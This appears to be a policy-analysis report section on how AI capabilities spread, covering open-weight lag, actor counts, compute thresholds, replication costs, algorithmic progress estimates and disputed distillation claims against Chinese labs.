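The Government Office for Science reports that frontier models could complete 12-hour tasks by February 2026. A model 18 months behind would manage tasks of about half an hour if the task length models can handle doubles every four months, or about two hours if it doubles every seven. A model that can handle half-hour tasks could fix a small bug unaided, and one that can handle two-hour tasks might build a modest feature.

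The office groups its scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off, and a six-month lag should matter less in the slow group. The table shows this for the difference in capability, where six months is a factor of 2.8 when task length doubles every four months and only 1.4 when it doubles every year. The same lag would matter more in Take-Off. If task length doubled every two months there (an invented figure), the public's six-month lag would be a factor of 8. That is more than the factor for an 18-month lag when task length doubles every seven months, so the public could be further behind in capability in Take-Off even though the lag is a third as long.

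A scenario writer who slows progress can't assume that the lag in months stays the same. Suppose open-weight models are 5 points behind the frontier. If both improve by 15 points a year, that is a lag of four months. If a chip shortage then slows everyone to 5 points a year, the lag becomes twelve months, even though the gap is still 5 points. If only the frontier slows, the open-weight models catch up and the lag shrinks. A slow scenario therefore needs to state why progress slows, because readers can't interpret its lag without knowing the cause.

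Six months can also be just as valuable in a slow world as in a fast one when the time is needed for preparation. A hospital trust might need a year to replace its vulnerable software, whatever the pace of AI. If it starts when a dangerous capability appears at the frontier, and everyone can download that capability six months later, the trust will finish six months too late in either world.

A month of lag also matters more near the point where a model becomes good enough for some purpose. By Ihle et al.'s figures, open models came closest to the frontier around the release of R1 in January 2025. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas later open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but being close to a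 frontier that is not yet very useful doesn't give people much.

The analyst firm RedMonk has tried to date when open-weight models became good enough to be useful, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports. It takes the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a rough standard and thinks open-weight models reached it in April 2026, or by July at the latest. That is a lag of five to eight months at the level of capability that many buyers care about.

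### Models tuned to the tests

All these figures depend on test scores, which developers can raise without making a model much more useful. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its benchmark results seemed to put it level with American models that were between 7 and 49 days old. scaling01 doubts that it had caught up.

The evidence for tuning is fairly good. Ihle and his co-authors found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch also accepts that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. It warns that its own estimate may therefore be too low.

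Private tests also have faults, some of which make the lag look too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Some supposedly private tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and this access may have let closed models pass some steps too early.

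Exaggeration by Chinese firms does not explain the difference. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared 194 scores reported by developers with independent tests of the same models. The reported scores were on average 5 percentage points too high, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. This doesn't rule out tuning, because a model tuned to a test will also do well when somebody else runs it.

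Public tests still seem useful for following changes in the lag over time, because it rises and falls in much the same way on the public and private benchmarks, even though the two sets have no test in common. The private tests are probably the better guide to the size of the lag. Ihle and his co-authors suspect that the lag on real work is longer still, since large closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models, but they call this speculation.

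### One score for many abilities

A model's composite score can be close to the frontier even if the model is weak at something important. According to @IT's report on RedMonk, Kimi K3 came third on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, but only tenth on the Vals Index, which has more practical tasks. Epoch found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In SPAR's data, the measured gap between the United States and China varies almost fivefold depending on the metric.

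The argument for using a composite is that single tests are noisy. A model can do unusually well on one test by luck, and that luck has a large effect on a lag measured from one record score to another. Averaging over many tests reduces this effect. A composite is also the only reasonable choice for a scenario about competition between general-purpose systems, because no single skill decides the outcome.

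Composite indexes change over time, however. In yaroslavvb's data from June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading closed model scored 60. Tom's Hardware later reported 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one. The gap had doubled from 9 points to 18, but in the meantime Artificial Analysis had revised the index and added tests on which Chinese models did worse, including one for invented facts. Some of the increase therefore reflects a change in which abilities the index measures.

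A general lag is enough for most scenarios. When the conclusions depend on one ability, such as finding security holes or planning a factory, the writer should also give the lag for that ability.

### When the clock starts and stops

The measured lag behind a frontier model depends on which date the count starts from. A developer finishes training the model, may let selected customers try it, and later releases it to everyone. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5 matched o3 a little over nine months after the release, which was more than thirteen months after the announcement.

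The trailing group has the same problem, since a company can announce an open-weight model long before anyone can download it. Meta took 96 days to publish the weights of Llama 3.1, and RedMonk finds that these delays are generally getting longer.

The lag between public releases can differ from the lag between developers. The public lag, *L*, is the number of months from the frontier model's general release to the publication of the matching weights. If the frontier developer finished its model *a* months before releasing it, and the open-weight developer finished its model *b* months before publishing the weights, then the developers are *L* + *a* − *b* months apart. The capability becomes free to download *L* + *a* months after it first exists. For example, if *L* is four, *a* is six and *b* is one, the developers are nine months apart and the capability becomes free to download after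 ten months.

Which clock to use depends on the question:

- For a race between developers or countries, count from completion to completion. How long each side waits before selling its model has little to do with who can build it.
- For businesses choosing between a closed service and a model they can run themselves, count from general release to the publication of weights, because neither option exists for them before then.
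- For officials preparing for misuse of a dangerous capability, count from completion to the publication of weights. This is how long defenders have in principle, although they can use the early months only if the developer tells them what it has built.

A serious objection to using completion dates is that outsiders rarely know when a developer finished a model. General release dates are public, so anyone can check a lag based on them. But Epoch notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition, and the staged releases of 2026 made the time between completion and general release harder to ignore. The practical answer is to publish the lag from general release as the measured value and to estimate the holding-back time separately, with a range. If a developer then starts keeping its models private for longer,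 *a* will rise even while the public lag stays at four months.

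## Counting the actors at a capability tier

A lag of four months could mean that one company is four months behind the frontier or that forty are, so a scenario also needs a count of actors. Let N(tier, date) be the number of distinct actors that have a system at or above the tier's lower bound on that date. Unless otherwise stated, N counts only actors that trained such a system themselves.

The number of actors depends heavily on whether we count developers or countries. Epoch AI has published a list, running to mid-2025, of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. They come from 12 developers in four countries (seven developers are American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi). A hospital choosing a supplier would care about the number of developers, while a diplomat drafting a treaty would care about the number of countries.

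We also need to decide what puts an actor in the tier. Epoch's list includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time. The list is cumulative, so developers stay on it even after they stop building large models.

Finally, the tier can be absolute or relative to the frontier. Epoch AI uses both kinds in its model database, where "large-scale" models took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train and "frontier" models were among the top five by training compute when they came out. A tier based on rank can't measure diffusion, because the top five always has five members. The count can change if the tier is based on distance from the leader, such as every model within a factor of ten of the largest.

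### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Ideally, we would test every system and count the developers whose systems pass. Regulators mostly use training compute instead. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to make it more capable. Developers can estimate compute before they start training, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Training also costs more as compute increases, so a threshold mostly spares small firms. One Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at full speed, so 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 53,000 chips running for a week.

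Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, now revoked, required developers to report models above 10<sup>26</sup>. New York's law also uses 10<sup>26</sup>, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law has a second tier for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. California uses the same compute threshold but counts fine-tuning toward it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

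Sorting developers by training compute can put some in the wrong capability tier. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU and US thresholds ignore the compute a model uses when it answers. It gives the example of a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. A count that uses a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would miss the developer of the second model.

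Training after the main run causes a similar problem. Heim and Koessler would leave it out of the measurement because in 2024 it usually added only about 1% to the compute, but they cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Leaving it out may be acceptable in a first filter for regulators, which is all they propose, but it is a serious flaw in a count of who has a capability, since two developers with equal compute could have very different systems.

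The figures are also uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that governments rely on what developers report. When developers report too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch could not rule out another 22 models that it believes fall just short of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, and doubling that threshold would remove four of the 12 developers on its list.

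*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says such proxies remain in use because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Scenario writers need that convenience less, so they could count the developers with a model that scores at least 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the level of GPT-5, and use compute only for developers whose models nobody has tested.

### Forecasts of the count

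Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They first projected the total compute used for AI, with median growth of 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then assumed that the largest training run each year would take between 5% and 50% of the training total.

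They divided the rest using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when each size band of models received about ten times as much total compute as the band a tenth of its size. They drew models at random from each band until its compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Tier | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
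| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The same forecast therefore supports both "the number of advanced models will more than triple in three years" and "the number will stay the same". The relative count stays flat because Kumar and Manning assume that compute is distributed in similar proportions every year, so the lower edge of the tier rises as the largest model grows. The flat count therefore follows largely from the method and is not strong evidence that the number of models near the frontier will stay the same.

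The forecast also assumes some diffusion. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale, so they gave more weight to futures in which the largest run takes a small share of the total, leaving room for more large models. Their intervals contain all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023, but this is a fairly weak test because they had fitted the model to data that included those years.

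Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment in the largest training run and reaches a similar result. It projects about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Both projections use Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. The database misses many smaller models, so both projections will probably undercount any tier that has fallen far behind the frontier.

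Epoch's scenarios are more useful than its median for building an axis. In 2030, the number of new models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute is 3 in the conservative scenario, 11 in the median and 56 in the aggressive one. In the conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep up the necessary investment. The count depends largely on how much it costs a newcomer to join them.

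All these forecasts count models, but a single developer often releases several. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI developers, assumed in 2025 that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations. They warned that the fixed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> might soon cover more than the most advanced models.

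Counts at lower tiers are much higher. In August 2026, the EU's AI Office requested information from more than 30 general-purpose model providers that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The total number of providers must be higher, since this count excludes those that had published summaries.

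### Unequal shares and the effective number

A raw count treats a giant and a newcomer as equals. Suppose ten developers share a market, with 45% each for two of them and 1.25% each for the other eight. N is ten, but a customer who dislikes both leaders has few real alternatives. The effective number corrects for this:

N<sub>eff</sub> = 1 / (s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + … + s<sub>N</sub>²)

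Here s<sub>i</sub> is the share of actor *i*, written as a fraction. The two large developers contribute 2 × 0.45² = 0.405 to the sum, and the eight small ones contribute 8 × 0.0125² = 0.00125. The effective number of actors is 1/0.40625, or about 2.5. If all ten had equal shares, the effective number would be 10. Economists use the same sum of squares, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration.

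Actors' shares can be of anything they divide between them, and the choice makes a large difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the number of notable models each organisation released in 2025, led by OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading American developers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The effective numbers below follow from these figures and Epoch's list of large models.

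| What the actors share | Actors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 20 organisations | 10 |
| Models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, to mid-2025 | 12 developers | 7.3 |
| Computing capacity, end of 2025 | 5 American developers | 4.5 |
| AI revenue, as reported in October 2026 | 2 American and 6 Chinese firms | At most 2.4 |

The last row is close to the invented example. Its figure is a maximum because it assumes equal revenue within each national group, and any inequality would lower it. The figure also leaves out Google and other large firms, so it covers only those eight companies.

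The effective number is less sensitive than N to where we set the tier's threshold. If the eight small developers in the example fell just below the tier, N would drop from ten to two, while the effective number would only fall from 2.5 to 2. But this lower sensitivity is a disadvantage when small actors matter as much as large ones, as they might if a developer with 1% of the market may still be able to build a dangerous system.

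### Cases that strain the count

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so counting both would count one actor twice. Partnerships are harder to count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies, and SpaceX, which owns another leading developer, rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. A sensible rule is to count the units that can independently decide to train and release a system, and to note which of them depend on another's hardware. Under this rule, the leading American companies in the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario count as one actor once they consolidate into a partnership with the government, even if all their laboratories stay open.

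If a state directs five companies, the number of actors to count depends on the question. They count as one actor when the question is about a treaty to pause development, because a single order could stop them all. For accidents, they may still count as five, since each company's engineers can make their own mistakes.

Developers can also build a model by further training someone else's. The largest such model described in *Thomson* (2026) took about 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold. A count based on compute therefore leaves out its makers, even if the model is nearly as capable as a frontier model. Epoch doesn't count such derivatives separately either. Leaving their makers out of a count of builders seems right, because they still need somebody else to publish the next base model. They do belong in a count of those who can run and modify a system.

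The number of organisations that can build a system at a given tier and the number that hold one differ most after an open release. Suppose six developers can build such a system, and one of them publishes its weights. If 2,000 other organisations download the model and have the hardware to run it, there are still six builders but now 2,006 holders. A regulator's register might not include the new holders. New York's law, for example, excludes companies that only use, license or host other developers' models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the broader criticism that existing thresholds set duties for developers but barely address who may obtain the capability downstream.

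### Whether fewer actors are safer

Some analysts think the number of actors matters more than anything else about diffusion, partly because small groups coordinate more easily. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a rule covering only a handful of developers costs less to enforce and lets regulators review each case more promptly and thoroughly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists the large number of independent actors among the conditions that make AI hard to govern, since no single actor can coordinate the rest. The number of pairs that might need to reach an understanding rises from 10 with five actors to 1,225 with fifty.

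A low count doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two rival states that can't inspect each other's data centres may find it harder to agree than twenty companies under one regulator. The effective number is sometimes a better guide than the count. If two of ten developers have 90% of the compute, an agreement between them would slow most frontier development whatever the other eight do. It would do little, however, about a danger that the eight could create alone.

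The second argument is that with more actors, it is more likely that at least one is reckless. If each of N actors independently has probability *p* of committing a harmful act in a given period, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. With *p* at 1%, this is about 5% for five actors and almost 40% for fifty.

The formula assumes that each actor's risk is independent, which is doubtful for AI developers. They copy each other's methods and may share suppliers, so a single flaw could affect them all. In the table, each actor's total risk stays at about 1%, but the part from a shared cause varies. In the middle column, a shared cause has a 0.5% chance of affecting everyone, and each actor has a separate risk of 0.5%.

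| Actors | Independent risks | Half shared | Entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 22.6% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 91.9% | 1% |

Shared causes lower the chance that any actor does harm but raise the chance that all of them do so at once. With fifty actors, the expected number of harmful acts is about 0.5 in every column. When the risk is entirely shared, that average comes from a 1% chance of fifty simultaneous harmful acts, which could be much worse than harmful acts that happen one at a time.

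Actors also change each other's behaviour. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) accepts that more actors make at least one failure more likely if safety requires a substantial level of caution. It adds that competitors may cut back on safety to keep up with each other. If they do, *p* rises with N and the formula understates the danger. But *p* could also fall as N rises. If fifty actors were careful enough to have a *p* of 0.4% each, compared with 4% for each of five actors, the chance of at least one harmful act would be about 18% in both cases.

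The strongest reason to report more than a count is that *p* differs between actors. If risks are independent, four careful developers with a 1% risk each and one reckless developer with a 30% risk have a 33% chance of at least one harmful act, while fifty very careful developers with a 0.1% risk each have a 5% chance. A scenario writer who raises N from five to fifty therefore needs to say who the 45 newcomers are and whether they built their systems or downloaded them.

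## The cost of replicating a capability

The number of actors that reach a capability tier depends largely on the replication cost, which is what a newcomer must spend to get there. Tracking this cost can give earlier warning of spread than counting developers. If five developers have reached a tier, the count stays at five until a sixth finishes its model, even if the cost of becoming the sixth has been falling for years.

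### Three costs with one name

Published figures for "the cost of a model" can refer to any of three quantities.

| Version | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Computing time for the run that produced the finished model | Earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries and data |
| Whole development effort | The final run and everything it depended on | Little, if the accounts are complete |
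| Distillation | Questions put to an existing model, and training on its answers | The cost of building the existing model |

A team that already knows the method might pay little more than the first cost, while a new team has to make its own mistakes and pays something closer to the second. The third cost is usually far lower, but it applies only when someone else has built the capability and the new team has access to it.

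The best-known figure is for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That is about 57 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked this against standard formulas, which predict about 2.5 million hours, so the figure is believable for the official training run. It excludes salaries, DeepSeek's earlier research, and its trial runs of architectures, algorithms and data. For GPT-3 and Meta's copy of it, discussed below, total computing cost about four times as much as the final run. The same ratio would put V3 at $20 million to $23 million, excluding salaries.

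### Why old capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. A developer turns money into computing operations, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips, then turns those operations into performance, at a rate that depends on the quality of the training methods. Both rates improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

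These improvements produce the access effect and the performance effect at the same time. Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on training, a mid-sized company $100 million and a university group $1 million, and the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. The mid-sized company can build what the leader builds today after about two years, and the university group can after a little over six. But after two years the leader can spend its $1 billion on a model that would cost $9 billion today, and it still spends ten times as much as the mid-sized company.

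Leaders also widen their advantage by raising their budgets faster than others can, and some design their own chips. They keep their methods secret, too. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. To use an unpublished method, a smaller developer has to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows it, or discover it independently.

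A developer's performance lead shrinks when a task has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the budget gains almost nothing by spending it on digits. Followers' costs keep falling until they reach the same ceiling. Even then, a leader may keep its customers, such as by building its model into products they already use. Where the aim is to beat an opponent, as in share trading or lawsuits, a very small performance lead can still be worth a great deal.

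A replication cost has to be stated for a specific capability, because in 2030 the capabilities of 2026 may be cheap to replicate while only the leader can afford the newest ones.

### The decline formula

If the cost of a capability falls by a constant factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

C(*t*) = C<sub>0</sub> / *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

where C<sub>0</sub> is the cost when somebody first achieves it. For a capability that first cost $100 million:

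| Years later | *r* = 3 | *r* = 6 | *r* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million | $6.3 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million | $390,000 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 | $24,000 |

The cost falls to $1 million after 4.2 years if *r* is 3, 2.6 years if it is 6, and 1.7 years if it is 16. A government with a four-year plan for dealing with a dangerous capability might finish just in time if *r* is 3, but would be far too late if it is 16.

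Most estimates of *r* are based on operations, not dollars. If the price of an operation keeps halving every two years, it falls by a factor of about 1.4 each year, so an *r* of 3 in operations becomes about 4.2 in dollars.

Some costs don't fall this way. With *r* at 16, the formula gives $95 after five years, which is implausibly low because someone still has to collect the data and run the project. If staff and data cost $2 million and get no cheaper, the total after two years is about $2.4 million, six times the figure in the table. The formula works best for large training runs in which computing accounts for most of the cost.

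### How large is *r*?

The longest series comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses more than 200 evaluations of language models, made between 2012 and 2023, on two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a set performance halved about every eight months, so *r* is about 3. The study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it to follow instructions or to reason at length.

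In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale to estimate progress in general capability. Their central estimate is about 6× per year, with a very wide range. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a higher estimate of 16× to 60× per year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using models from 2023 to 2025.

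| Estimate | What it measures | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a set level of text prediction | 2.8 (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Training compute for a set general capability | About 6, very uncertain |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct method | Least compute used so far to reach a set capability | About 10 (results from 2 to 400) |
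| MIRI | Least compute used so far to reach a set index score | 16 (median) or about 60 (weighted average) |

MIRI took a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and, for each one, found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A line through those models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. The median across levels was a factor of 16, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was close to 60. Two models from China's Alibaba make the result more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests. That pace would be a factor of 40 a year.

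The main method in the 2025 paper instead treats a model's capability as *k* log(F) + *b*, where F is the model's training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with log(F), and *b* is the quality of the methods. Progress is the rise in *b*, which is converted back into compute by dividing by *k*. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the estimate of *k* comes from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. The small sample matters a lot because *k* ends up in an exponent. For a given rise in *b*, halving *k* squares *r*, so an *r* of 6 would become 36.

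MIRI's method also has weaknesses. It picks out the models with the lowest compute, so an underestimate for one model can set the trend. The results for individual score levels range from about 2 to about 30,000. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the 2025 paper, saw this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for the result. When MIRI's author removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell only to 44, and Shah accepted that he had been wrong on this point. His other objections are harder to answer. Newer models have had more chance to train for the tests, and many of them reason at length before answering, which saves training compute but takes more compute each time someone uses the model.

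The two sides were closer than their headline numbers. Both forecast how much less training compute a model would need to roughly match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had scored 65.9 on the index with about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. MIRI's author expected that by 29 September 2026 a model would score 65 with a twentieth of that compute. Shah's central guess was about a thirteenth, though he thought the index would overstate real catch-up. Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, so checking the forecasts would take some care. Shah also agrees that 3 is too low for catch-up. For a scenario about newcomers matching an existing level of performance, a central value of 10 to 20 seems reasonable, with 3 as a cautious low case. MIRI's author gives 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, and a writer who picks one value should test the scenario's conclusions across much of that range.

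### Catching up and moving ahead

Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of progress as one. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a model has already done. Frontier progress is how much more the leading developers could achieve with the same compute by using better methods. Nobody can observe frontier progress directly, so researchers usually estimate it by training old designs at several sizes and extrapolating to sizes that nobody has tried.

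Followers already know that the goal is possible, so they don't spend money finding out, and they may know roughly how the leader did it. They can also train on text written by the leader's model, which may be much better training data than text from the internet. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may really be better data. If so, and if much of the better data comes from stronger models, followers depend on a leader for their progress.

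The first model to reach a capability level can use much more compute than necessary. Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to reach one of the score levels. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, according to the estimates. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. A follower that overtakes an inefficient leader will seem to have made very fast progress, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate that rate to the frontier.

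Small developers may get less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older designs it replaced. For very small models, at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, all the innovations tested together made training only about 8 times more efficient. The gains were far larger for big models, and most of them came from the move to transformers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that some advances help only at large scale. A university group therefore can't assume that its costs will fall at the rate measured for models a million times larger.

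### How others replicated GPT-3

In 2022, Ben Cottier studied an early case in detail in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came in May 2022. Cottier's estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets, show how much cheaper the copy was.

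| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final training run became seven times cheaper in two years, or about 2.7 times a year. Most of the saving probably came from better chips, since the Nvidia A100s that Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's V100s. Meta had copied the original design fairly closely. In March 2022, DeepMind published a better way of balancing a model's size against its training data, which Cottier thinks would have cut the cost by another factor of three.

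Cost was the main obstacle for everyone but the largest laboratories. Cottier estimated that a typical project of this kind spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, and 31 times as much as on collecting raw data. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class had come from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one.

Talent came next, and a team could partly replace it with money. Cottier estimated that with about $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have replicated GPT-3, because the training run had to work almost the first time. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could pay for failed runs. Replicating GPT-3 on the same date could therefore cost $2 million or $10 million, depending on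 the team.

Publication seems to have mattered most to the laboratories that already had the money and the people. DeepMind and Google could have built a model like GPT-3 earlier but hadn't realised how useful it would be. Cottier guessed that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken about six months (with a range of 1 to 18) for anyone else to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. Free software for training large models and donated computing time also helped less wealthy developers. OpenAI held its GPT-3 paper back for about four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper for about nine, and Cottier thinks both delays slowed the spread.

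These numbers are one researcher's best guesses about a period when leading models cost far less than they do now. The ranking of the obstacles is more likely to still hold than the cost estimates.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original technique, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible output. Outsiders rarely see those probabilities, so most distillation today trains the student on the teacher's answers, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also counts distillation as authorized when an open model's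 licence permits it.

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that training a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 1.2 million chip-hours from scratch and about 622 through distillation, a difference of nearly 2,000 times. The 622 chip-hours can't include the compute used to train the teacher model.

American developers say that Chinese competitors have used distillation on a huge scale without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory. According to Caixin's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the agencies allege that DeepSeek trained its R1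 model partly on distilled data, which would make the company's claims of using very little computing power false. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation later that month, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

China's Ministry of Commerce calls the accusations groundless and says distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published the server logs or training data that would settle the newest claims. Both the accusers and the accused have a commercial interest in the outcome.

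Even if the accounts of large-scale copying are right, it is unclear how much of Chinese models' progress the copying explains. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a US official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks that a stronger model's answers give a student a very good start in reasoning, but that Chinese progress would continue without them. One technical reason to agree is that frontier models now learn many of their skills by trial and error. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that a student which only imitates the resulting behaviour does much worse over long tasks. Anthropic itself says that distilling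 at scale still takes advanced chips.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If Chinese progress then continued at the same pace, distillation would look less important. But the Chinese laboratories reportedly switched to distilling OpenAI's models, which would make this test unreliable.

This uncertainty affects the scenario writer's choice of *r*. MIRI deliberately kept distilled models in its data because followers normally have access to stronger models. Its estimate may therefore be too high for a future in which leading developers hide their models or sell them only to trusted customers. A scenario with tightly closed access should probably use a lower *r* than one with open access.

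### Inputs that are not for sale

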